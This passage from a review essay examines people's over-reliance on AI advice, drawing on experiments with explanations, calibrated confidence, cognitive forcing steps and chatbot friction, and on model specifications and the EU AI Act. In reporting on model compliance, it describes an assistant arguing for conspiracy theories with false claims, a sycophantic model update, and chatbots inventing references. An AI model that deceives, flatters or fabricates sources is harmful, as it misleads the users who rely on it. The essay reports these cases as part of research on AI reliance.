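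Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the evidence easier to reach by putting it on the same screen as the answer. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. For each claim, the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct predicted "true" or "false" and gave a percentage certainty score. Participants could click to reveal the two documents behind the prediction. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the prediction or do more research.

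One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model correctly predicted that this was false. Every participant saw the prediction and the score. One group also saw a sentence that only restated both. Another saw reasons for the verdict, namely that the claim came from a passage someone had cut short. The full passage said that a badly placed windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The last group saw reasons for the level of certainty, based on where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim.

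The discrimination row is again calculated from the two rows above it.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right predictions | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong predictions | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Discrimination | 37.3 points | 36.6 points | 39.3 points |
| Used high-certainty predictions | 64.5% | 65.6% | 57.9% |
| Used low-certainty predictions | 43.8% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
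| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People in all three groups used right predictions about twice as often as wrong ones. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often they used the predictions, and its effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong predictions. But explanations made people check less. Just over half of those who had one opened every document, compared with 83% of those who didn't. People seem to have treated the explanation as a substitute for reading the evidence, although this did no visible harm in this experiment.

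Only three participants never opened a document. Warren and colleagues attribute this partly to convenience, since earlier studies that required people to follow links to other websites found click rates of only 10% to 28%. They conclude that access to evidence enabled people to judge the predictions well. That is plausible, but everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. Participants could also decline a prediction without committing to the opposite answer, which makes wrong predictions easier to turn down than in Kim's experiment, where people had to choose between two answers.

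Jingyi Sun, who worked on the study, included it in her thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The study is the source of the correlation of .425 between questionnaire ratings and how often people followed the AI. That figure is doubtful because the paper also reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups. All of these could be true only if the groups differed a lot in average trust. The paper found no such difference, so one of the correlations probably has the wrong sign.

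The documents in the experiment were real, and the researchers told participants to consider them reasonably reliable, but assistants don't always provide sources that good. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation that found AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and unsupported statements, and a case study in which ChatGPT invented medical references. People who never open a cited source can't discover that it doesn't exist, and the citation may make them trust the answer more.

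A quotation takes less effort to check than a link. A model can invent quotations too, but a developer can prevent this by having ordinary software copy the passage from the document. The passage may still be irrelevant or incomplete. The windmill claim began as a shortened quotation, and an assistant could quote a real leaflet that gives the disease test's 99% accuracy but not the number of false alarms. Participants in Warren's experiment tended to find evidence more credible if it contained statistics, even though they didn't know where it came from. A quotation is therefore most useful if it contains what the reader needs to test the conclusion, and if the surrounding text is one click away.

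### Stated uncertainty

An assistant can say how sure it is, in words or as a probability. This helps if readers check doubtful answers more carefully and accept the others. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. According to Kim and colleagues, research on language models has found that only some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on the models appropriately.

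Statements of confidence help only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the assistant is right. For example, 80% of the answers it calls 80% certain should be correct. Developers can test this by collecting many such answers to questions with known solutions.

The train ticket example illustrates the value of calibration. The traveller has $50 at stake, and a $3 check finds 80% of mistakes, so checking is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of a mistake is above 7.5%. When her assistant was wrong 10% of the time and didn't indicate how certain it was, she checked every answer, at an average total cost of $4.00, including losses from mistakes the check missed.

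Suppose the assistant now tells her that 80% of its answers have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and that the rest have a 40% chance. She checks only the doubtful ones. If the figures are calibrated, her average cost is

0.8 × (0.025 × $50) + 0.2 × ($3 + 0.4 × 0.2 × $50) = $2.40

If they have nothing to do with accuracy, and both kinds of answer are wrong 10% of the time, it is

0.8 × (0.1 × $50) + 0.2 × ($3 + 0.1 × 0.2 × $50) = $4.80

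Meaningless error estimates leave a user worse off than no estimates. Calibration alone isn't enough, because an assistant that was wrong 10% of the time and called every answer 10% likely to be wrong would be perfectly calibrated, but the user would still have to check everything.

The certainty scores in Warren's experiment were meaningless, because the researchers chose the claims so that high-certainty predictions were right no more often than low-certainty ones. People still used high-certainty predictions 62.6% of the time and low-certainty ones 46.5% of the time. This shows that stated certainty influences reliance, which makes it dangerous when it is badly calibrated.

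The scores were also hard to interpret. The researchers calculated them from how evenly the model's output was divided between "true" and "false", which is not the chance that the verdict is right. The verdict that the windmill claim was false had a certainty score of 31%, which a reader could take to mean that the claim was probably true. Explaining the uncertainty in words didn't always help, and one participant described some of these explanations as "very contradictory".

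Stating uncertainty can make people reject right answers. In Cohen's LSAT study, people who saw the AI's probabilities accepted 7.5 points fewer right answers than people who saw only its answer, though with 20 people in each group this could be chance. An alternative is to use the system's confidence to choose what to show. Kornowicz describes a 2023 study by Ma and others in which over-reliance fell when people saw an explanation in every case but a recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right. This depends on calibration too, because an overconfident system will still show recommendations that are wrong.

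Users may also learn to ignore hedging if it is too common. An assistant might get 90 of 100 answers right and hedge on all 10 mistakes, but also on 45 of the right ones. Users who check the 55 hedged answers will find that 45 are correct, and may reasonably stop checking. A warning attached to every reply is even less useful, because it doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. The icon in Liao and Sundar's health chatbot was a warning of this kind and had no detectable effect.

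Blanchard and colleagues summarise a related experiment in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of its false claims on their reasoning. The warning lacked this second effect from the start, so the result is not evidence that warnings wear off. To show that users learn to ignore hedging, an experiment would have to follow the same people over many answers and vary how often the hedged ones turned out to be wrong.

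### Contrast with the reader's likely mistake

A contrastive explanation covers why the answer is one thing rather than another, and it can address the mistake a reader is most likely to make. An assistant that had the right answer about the disease could first acknowledge that a 99% accurate test seems to imply a 99% chance of being ill, then explain that this overlooks the false alarms among healthy people. If it explained only the 9% figure, the reader might still believe that the chance was 99%.

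Warren and colleagues mention a 2025 paper by Buçinca and others whose title reports that contrastive explanations that anticipate people's misconceptions can improve decision-making skills. Skill differs from reliance because someone who has learned why the 99% answer is tempting can avoid it with the next test result, with or without an assistant. Warren's group also cite work in which contrasting information drew attention to inconsistencies between an explanation and the AI's output, which can help people question the output.

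Miller is more critical. He considers ordinary contrastive explanations persuasive because they compare other options only with the recommended one, and always in its favour. A doctor can ask why the diagnosis is melanoma and not basal cell carcinoma, but not what evidence supports basal cell carcinoma.

This matters most when the AI is wrong. If a question has two possible answers, the "mistake" that the assistant corrects is then the right answer. The assistant in the disease example did this when the person asked about rarity. Contrastive explanations therefore probably raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, which helps only if the assistant is usually right. Asking the assistant to also make the best case for the other answer would give the reader a fairer comparison, but the reply would be longer and carry the same risk of unjustified doubt as any two-sided explanation.

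### Correcting conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

A system is less likely to correct the wrong thing when the mistake can be identified in advance, as when people misread an explanation whose limits are known. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) developed a chat that checks users' questions for such misreadings.

They began by interviewing nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation was an ICE curve, which shows how an applicant's score would change if a single fact about them were different. All nine used the shape or steepness of these curves to judge which facts had mattered most to the applicant's current score, which the curves can't show. For example, the score might depend steeply on payment record, but an applicant with an average record neither gains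 nor loses from it compared with other applicants.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they hide details people need to interpret them correctly. People filled the gaps with assumptions. Showing them several explanations on a dashboard didn't reliably correct the resulting misunderstandings, and some people took apparent agreement between two explanations as proof that they had read the first one correctly. An ordinary explanation chat, which answered each question with a suitable explanation, also often left the original misunderstanding in place.

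Before answering, the Navigator uses a language model to work out what the user wants to know and compare it with notes the researchers wrote on the purpose, workings and limits of the explanation on the screen. If someone looking at an ICE curve asks which fact matters most, the chat explains why the curve can't show this, then presents an explanation that can. Ordinary software calculates the explanations, so the language model doesn't have to supply the numbers.

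In an online experiment, 316 people saw either ICE curves or feature importance, the kind of explanation that SHAP produces. Within each half, one group saw only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. A second group used a chat that pointed out the explanation's limits but offered no further explanation, and a third used the full Navigator. Chat users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. The chat then closed, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. The right answer to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

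| | Explanation only | Chat about limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance: answerable questions right | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature importance: unanswerable questions recognised | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves: unanswerable questions recognised | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Average time, both halves | 10.1 min | 15.7 min | 16.2 min |

The full Navigator helped people recognise unanswerable questions significantly more often than either alternative did. Scores on answerable questions also rose, by about 13 points with both kinds of explanation, so people got better at telling the two kinds of question apart. About 78% of the questions they put to the chats went beyond what the explanation could show, so they saw many replies about limits. If these replies had simply taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often, their scores on answerable questions would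 have fallen.

Part of the improvement over the explanation alone may come from the extra six minutes. The Navigator's advantage over the chat about limits can't come from extra time, since the two took almost equally long. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing an explanation that does answer the question makes the first one's limits clearer. Even so, users of the full Navigator missed between a third and two fifths of the unanswerable questions.

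The paper gives overall scores for feature importance of 49.3% without a chat and 76.0% with the full Navigator, but its separate results imply 44.3% and 71.6%. The gain is about 27 points either way.

This is better evidence for conversation as a remedy than most of the earlier studies provide, because a follow-up question revealed the user's misunderstanding and the reply corrected it. However, the experiment measured whether people understood the explanations, not whether they relied on the model. Someone who knows that an ICE curve can't rank the facts about an applicant may still accept a mistaken refusal.

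The method also relies on notes about a few well-understood explanation methods. No such notes exist for the reasons a language model generates for each answer, but developers could write them for common kinds of evidence, such as the accuracy of medical tests. The last reply in the table of rewritten answers shows what the result might look like. An assistant with a note on test accuracy could recognise that the 99% figure doesn't answer the question, whether the user or the assistant had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

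## Safeguards in what the user is asked to do

Chat users in Xuan's experiment had to ask at least five questions about each applicant. Without that rule, some would probably have stopped before asking the question that revealed their misunderstanding. Other safeguards change the steps a user goes through before accepting an answer, without changing the explanation.

### Answering first, waiting or asking for advice

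Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think before they can accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people rarely evaluate each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, so a better explanation does little good unless something makes them read it.

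The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended a swap and gave figures for the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. 75% of the time, it identified the right ingredient to remove.

Two ordinary designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence figure when the AI's confidence was low. Three other designs added a forcing step. In the first, people answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

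The paper doesn't report how often people followed right advice, but its averages imply it. For the ingredient to remove, people with the ordinary designs were right 56% of the time overall and 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, so

0.56 = 0.75 × (share of right advice followed) + 0.25 × 0.08

which gives about 72%. The table uses the same calculation for the other figures on right advice.

| | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
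|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove: followed wrong advice | 64% | 48% |
| Ingredient to remove: followed right advice | about 72% | about 67% |
| Whole swap: followed wrong advice | 30% | 26% |
| Whole swap: followed right advice | about 46% | about 41% |

The fall from 64% to 48% was significant (p = .003), but the fall from 30% to 26% was not. Discrimination between right and wrong advice rose from about 8 points to 19 for the ingredient to remove. For the whole swap it stayed at about 15, so people accepted less of both right and wrong advice. The results differed possibly because anyone could see in the photograph the bread or rice that the AI had missed, whereas the best replacement depended partly on a database of flavour molecules.

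Forcing also left much of the harm from wrong AI advice in place. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people without any AI. Overall accuracy was the same with forcing as with the ordinary designs.

According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The average ratings only weakly support this. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but trust (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) did not differ significantly. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from each other in performance or ratings. The evidence for the claimed trade-off is mainly correlational. People who trusted or liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong, but that would also happen if trusting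 people follow more advice whatever the design.

Buçinca and colleagues split participants by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys mental effort. They conclude that forcing helped people high in this trait more. Among those people, over-reliance when choosing which ingredient to remove fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. But the gains in correct choices on these questions were similar, at 21 and 17 points, and the researchers tested each half separately instead of testing whether the effects differed. People high in the trait were also the only half to trust and like the forcing designs less.

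With the ordinary designs in this experiment, people with a low need for cognition followed 50% of the wrong advice, while the others followed 77%. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people low in this trait are more likely to over-rely, but these figures suggest the opposite. However, people low in the trait also made more mistakes of their own, which leaves fewer cases to count as over-reliance.

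Most experiments on reliance already make people answer before they see the AI's advice. In He's loan experiment, which did this, people with explanations still accepted at least 85% of the wrong advice. Answering first may reduce over-reliance compared with seeing the advice immediately, but it doesn't prevent it.

### Questioning an assistant's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing on a newer kind of output, the plans in which some assistants list the steps they intend to take before carrying out a long task. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed plans, and the drafts based on them, for five writing tasks such as summarising product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones.

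Participants first judged whether the plan and draft were ready to use. One group then picked a step and named an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then judged the output again.

Naming assumptions reduced over-reliance most and didn't increase mental load. Combining the two exercises had no clear advantage and may have been worse. But people considered the "what if" exercise more helpful, so a company that chose by asking users would probably pick the less effective one. Naming assumptions probably worked better because an assumption can be false now, while imagining that a step failed gives little evidence about whether the step is right. In the rare disease example, naming what the 1%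 figure assumes could lead someone to the missing information about rarity.

### A disclaimer, highlighted words and an implied answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three small changes to advice from GPT-4o. The 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice that was randomly good or bad.

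A control group saw an answer with reasons. A second group saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw highlights on words the model had been unsure about, in red for probabilities below about 37% and in pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The probability is the model's chance of choosing that particular word, which may be low because several synonyms would fit. The fourth group had to work out the answer from an argument that didn't name it or a calculation without its last step.

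The table covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

| | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: over-reliance | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| LSAT: under-reliance | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| LSAT: discrimination | 10 points | 27 points | 14 points | 21 points |
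| Jars: over-reliance | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45% |
| Jars: under-reliance | 20% | 26% | 20% | 55% |
| Jars: discrimination | 19 points | 21 points | 22 points | 0 points |

On the LSAT questions, highlighting and the implied answer significantly reduced over-reliance but also increased under-reliance, though not significantly. Only the disclaimer reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the share of good advice people followed divided by the share of bad advice they followed. Only the disclaimer improved this ratio significantly (p = .04).

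That result is fragile because neither of the disclaimer's separate effects was clearly significant (p = .05 for over-reliance and p = .2 for under-reliance) and each person answered only two LSAT questions. The tests also seem to be one-sided, meaning they test for a change in only one direction, because the paper gives p = .5 where two groups have the same rate. A two-sided test would give about 1 there, and about .08 for the disclaimer's ratio.

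In the jar task, no measure significantly improved the ratio. When the answer was only implied, people failed to follow good advice much more often, and this under-reliance rose from 20% to 55%. The paper reports p = .17 for that rise, which is probably an error, since a smaller rise under a looser definition of following the advice has p < .001. People may have skipped the final calculation and kept their own estimate.

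The difference between the tasks is consistent with *In Search of Verifiability*. People can check an answer to an LSAT question by rereading the question, but they can't check an estimate of the beans in a jar by looking again, because many of the beans are hidden.

The disclaimer added little time. Highlighting significantly increased the time people spent on the advice relative to their first answer, and the implied answer nearly doubled it for the jars. All three made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made them rate it as less accurate and feel less confident. The extra time and doubt didn't reliably lead to better decisions.

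### Questions and reflection in writing

An assistant can also ask questions instead of stating reasons. In the rare disease example, it might ask how many of the 99,900 healthy people would test positive. A user who works this out finds the error without being told. But an assistant that makes that error itself might ask how often a 99% accurate test is wrong. The user would then reach the same false conclusion and think they had reasoned it out alone.

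In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six chatbots designed to be harder to use. One responded only with questions. Another required prompts of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many. A third asked users to draft their own response before it gave one, and a fourth blurred its reply unless users held down four keys at once. Twenty-four people wrote one paragraph of 50 to 80 words with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI.

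All six designs increased people's workload and their sense of owning the text. With the questions-only chatbot, people rated their ownership 4.25 out of 5, compared with 2.00 for the ordinary chatbot, and later recalled about twice as much of what they had written. The paragraphs took about three minutes longer to write, roughly double the time. One participant who already had an argument wanted supporting information and found the questions frustrating.

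When people wrote a short paragraph without AI, they remembered even more of it and finished faster than with any of the six chatbot designs. The experiment didn't measure whether people accepted false claims, and people can remember a paragraph and feel that it is their own even if it is wrong.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes a reflective interface that doesn't obstruct the writer. The writer pastes in any AI text they have consulted, and bars beside the draft show how closely it matches that text in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment. In an experiment with 47 people, the researchers had found that seeing an AI suggestion made people's writing more similar to it, mostly when the suggestion was a complete answer.

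Only four students tried the interface. One worked to bring the bars down, while another concluded from them that there was room to rely on the AI more. Both responses were reasonable, since the bars measure similarity, not error. For example, rewording the false claim that a 99% accurate test leaves a 1% chance of a mistake would lower the wording bar without correcting the claim.

### Training and tools for checking

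Training users before they encounter a wrong answer could help. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. These people may also differ in other ways, such as being better at searching, so this doesn't establish that teaching the same knowledge would work. The short video about LLMs as machines is closer to a test of training. It made viewers less likely to rely on inconsistent answers, but it was tested on only one kind of error and in a single session.

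Teaching users that a tool can be wrong may help only modestly, because it doesn't tell them which answers to doubt. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which steps that forced doctors to think more carefully while making a diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching them about common errors in advance.

Checking tools help users assess a particular answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested one that compares the claims in an assistant's answers about research papers with the evidence for them. Compared with a plain interface, the tool lowered people's trust in the language model but did not significantly change their reliance (p = .313) or confidence. The test statistics imply only 26 participants, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. *PaperTrail* suggests that people may have trusted the model less but the transparent system as a whole more. Measuring trust alone would have made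 the tool look successful, and the same could be true of the required verification button in Liao and Sundar's health chatbot.

### The measures side by side

The table gives each change relative to the study's ordinary AI condition, in percentage points where a figure is available. The figures for Buçinca's group are for the ingredient to remove, and those for Bo's group are for the LSAT questions.

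| Step added | Acceptance of wrong answers | Acceptance of right answers | Time or goodwill | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, wait or request advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | −16 | about −5 | Seemed more complex | 199 people, meals |
| Name an assumption (Ghosh and colleagues) | Lower | – | No extra mental load; less popular than "what if" | 214 people, AI plans |
| Read a disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | −12 | +5 | Little extra time; seemed less helpful | 400 people in four groups |
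| Interpret highlighted words (Bo and colleagues) | −18 | −14 | Longer; lowest ratings | Same experiment |
| Work out an implied answer (Bo and colleagues) | −19 | −8 | Longest; seemed less helpful | Same experiment |
| Respond to questions (Chen and Gero) | Not measured | Not measured | About 3 minutes more per paragraph | 24 people, short texts |
| Watch similarity bars (Welzel and Vincent) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 4 students, own texts |
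| Compare claims with evidence (*PaperTrail*) | No significant change in reliance overall | No significant change in reliance overall | Lower trust in the model | 26 people, research papers |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Bo's group counted only disagreements and the tasks differed in how easily people could check the advice. Still, every measure with figures reduced acceptance of wrong answers, and all but the disclaimer seem to have also reduced acceptance of right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy. Highlighting, for example, would prevent 18 wrong decisions per 100 pieces of bad advice and lose 14 right ones per 100 pieces of good advice. Among disagreements, if all errors matter equally, it stops being worthwhile once more than about 56% of the advice is good.

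### Habit and commercial pressure

These experiments provide little evidence about the effects of weeks of use. Buçinca's took about 15 minutes, Bo's about 10, and the sessions with Chen and Gero's chatbots about an hour. A forcing step may work at first because it is unfamiliar. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a constant disclaimer, as people ignore repeated false alarms.

Some people get around the extra steps much sooner than that. When Chen and Gero's chatbot required longer prompts, one participant padded them with strings of repeated letters and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Both met the requirement without doing the thinking it was supposed to encourage. Users who must give their own answer before seeing the advice could likewise enter anything.

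Companies also have reasons to remove such steps. All three of Bo's measures made the advice seem less helpful, including the disclaimer, which had the best results. A company that compares versions of its assistant by users' ratings would therefore keep the control version. Users who dislike a slow assistant can also switch to a faster one, though this is harder for a doctor using a hospital's system than for someone choosing an app. None of these experiments tested such competition, so the pressure to remove these steps is only a plausible inference from the ratings.

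Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. In the train ticket example, checking only the doubtful answers cut the traveller's average cost from $4.00 to $2.40, and a system that required checks only for those answers would save her the same amount. The other answers are wrong 2.5% of the time. Checking one costs $3 and saves an average of $1, so she would have good reason to resent being required to do it.

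Targeting should also slow the loss of attention, since interruptions would be rarer and more often justified. But like other uses of an assistant's stated confidence, it depends on that confidence being well calibrated.

Friction may have a longer-term benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance on a particular answer from overdependence, a pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgment and learning. Someone who accepts only right answers can still lose the ability to work them out. People recalled more after using Chen and Gero's questions-only chatbot, which may mean that some friction keeps them more involved, but the study tested recall within the same hour. To find out whether skills last, researchers would have to assign people to assistants with and without forcing steps for months, then test both groups without AI. The same trial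 could include occasional wrong answers and record how often people accept them in the first week and the last.

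## Rules for assistants' behaviour and legal duties

A company that sells an assistant can drop any safeguard its users dislike, unless its own rules or the law prevent it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes its Model Spec as a living document that outlines intended behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic acknowledges in the preface that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

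OpenAI ranks its rules by how easily someone can override them. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. A user-level default holds until someone explicitly changes it, while context alone can override a guideline. In the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, asking for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, the lowest, to avoid being paternalistic.

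*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" as user-level rules in that edition, but "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline. The first edition, presented in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, also had the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". That default makes sense for political opinions, but taken literally it would stop an assistant from correcting someone who thinks a positive result from a 99% accurate test means a 99% chance of being ill.

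Anthropic mostly prefers judgment to fixed rules. It worries that a model trained to always recommend professional help might learn to protect itself instead of helping the person. But it concedes that rules make violations easier to identify, so its preference for judgment will make it harder for outsiders to check whether Claude complies. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* (thezvi) reproduces the constitution's list of honesty qualities. According to the passage quoted there, people should be able to trust what AI tells them, both about itself and about the world. By the definitions used earlier, the first requires faithful explanations and the second requires correct answers.

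| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Do not lie (February 2025) | Truthful, transparent, forthright |
| Confidence | Express uncertainty (February 2025); be clear about capabilities and limits (August 2026) | Calibrated |
| Manipulation | Don't try to change anyone's mind (May 2024); assume an objective point of view (February 2025) | Non-deceptive, non-manipulative |
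| Agreeing with users | Don't be sycophantic (February 2025) | Avoid sycophancy |
| Dependence | Avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance (October 2025) | Avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest |

OpenAI's rule on dependence is at root level, but it concerns emotional closeness and loneliness more than acting on wrong answers. Anthropic's rule also covers ordinary tasks, and accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. Anthropic also wants people to leave a conversation feeling better off. That is a weaker standard, because someone who has just accepted a convincing wrong answer may feel better off.

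### "Are you sure?"

Suppose the assistant tells the traveller from the train example that her ticket is valid on the later train, and she asks, "Are you sure?" The assistant answered from general knowledge, without seeing the ticket conditions. Her question adds no evidence about the ticket, so the assistant has no reason to change its answer. But "yes, I'm sure" would overstate what it knows. In a good reply, the assistant would admit that it hasn't seen the conditions, say how likely its answer is to be right, and tell her what to look for if she checks.

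OpenAI's guideline "Express uncertainty" calls for a reply like this, but a traveller who had been asking for short, definite answers all day might override it. The rule against lying is harder to override but fits the case less well, since an overconfident model may not be stating anything it represents as false. The newer section on capabilities and limits seems more relevant.

Anthropic's test is whether she would, on reflection, endorse relying on the assistant, and the result depends on how much is at stake and how often the assistant is wrong. If $50 is at stake and the assistant is wrong about such tickets 10% of the time, checking is worth her time, so she presumably wouldn't endorse taking its word. If it is wrong only 2.5% of the time, pressing her to read the conditions would waste her time. The assistant can't apply the test well unless it knows roughly how often it is wrong about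 questions of this kind.

There is little evidence on how well models comply. *SpecEval* (2025), which compares models' behaviour with their developers' published specifications, concludes that significant gaps remain. It cites the flattering GPT-4o update, which broke OpenAI's own rule against sycophancy. Developers also test adherence themselves. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced early results in 2025, and *Claude's Constitution*, by hugobowne, describes an Anthropic evaluation called Constitutional Adherence. But a score averaged over many rules wouldn't show how a model handles the traveller's question. To measure that, a researcher would have to ask "Are you sure?" after the model answers many questions with known solutions, then count how often it expresses certainty, how often it is right when it does, and how often it changes a right answer.

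The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues test the rules about manipulation less directly. Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theories when told to, often with false claims, which is hard to reconcile with a constitution under which Claude should be truthful and non-manipulative. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually resisted the same instruction. Neither result predicts how the models behave when nobody asks them to mislead, but the difference shows that a written commitment to honesty isn't enough by itself.

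Product updates can also change how confident an assistant sounds. OpenAI reports that a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reflected user feedback and reduced both unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrasing. Users can judge whether a caveat interrupts the conversation, but they are less able to judge whether it was unnecessary, because a warning about a mistake looks superfluous to anyone who hasn't noticed the mistake.

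### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies many of its duties only to high-risk systems. These include systems that assess whether people are creditworthy, such as one that advises a loan officer. An assistant that answers a question about a train ticket would not normally count as high-risk, but some of the Act's other rules still apply to it.

| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
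|---|---|---|
| 5 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| 50 | Tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| 14 | Design high-risk systems so that human overseers can remain aware of automation bias | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
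| 86 | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect | Tied to the high-risk rules, so probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

The later dates come from the Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if they seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban would probably cover a chatbot built to talk cancer patients out of chemotherapy, but probably not one that causes someone to lose $50 on a train ticket. It is less clear whether the ban applies when training on approval unintentionally makes an assistant's mistakes more convincing. The Act's recitals (its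 introductory explanations) say that a company need not have intended the harm, but a court would still have to decide whether the technique itself was purposeful.

Article 14 also covers unintended over-reliance. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not change much, since the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's health chatbot had no detectable effect. A bank's supplier could plausibly meet the wording with training material and an on-screen notice, and the loan officer might still accept the same mistakes. Article 50's requirement to tell people they are talking to an AI gives them even less help in spotting a particular wrong answer.

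Under Article 86, the applicant who was refused a loan could ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had already created rights to explanation for some automated decisions. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write that this made explanation "a compliance necessity".

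A company can comply with the rules and still mislead people, because several explanations can be true of the same decision. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rejected job applicant. One explanation tells him that he would have got an interview if his CV had included the programming language Python. A SHAP ranking for the same decision puts Python below several other features, although changing those might not have got him the interview. If the employer sends him only the ranking, he may spend months improving the wrong things, even though nothing he was told is false.

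Greene and colleagues also describe how advertising could influence this choice. They propose a platform on which companies bid to place adverts next to explanations, so that a school could advertise a Python course to the rejected applicant. They argue that the income could make explanations more widely available, but warn that it could conflict with the reasons for requiring them. An employer could, for example, attract more advertisers by adding unnecessary features to an explanation, creating what they call a "spam explanation". If Python alone would have got the applicant an interview, but the explanation also mentions a management certificate, he might pay for a second course he didn't need. A court might decide that such an explanation isn't meaningful, but the applicant would first have to find out that Python was enough.

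### Measuring over-reliance before release

To know whether Article 14 works, a regulator would need to measure how often overseers accept wrong advice. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that regulation can't be effective without precise measures of when and where over-reliance occurs, and that measuring it should become central to LLM research and deployment. They don't say at what stage to measure it, but testing before release would let a developer fix problems before they reach the public.

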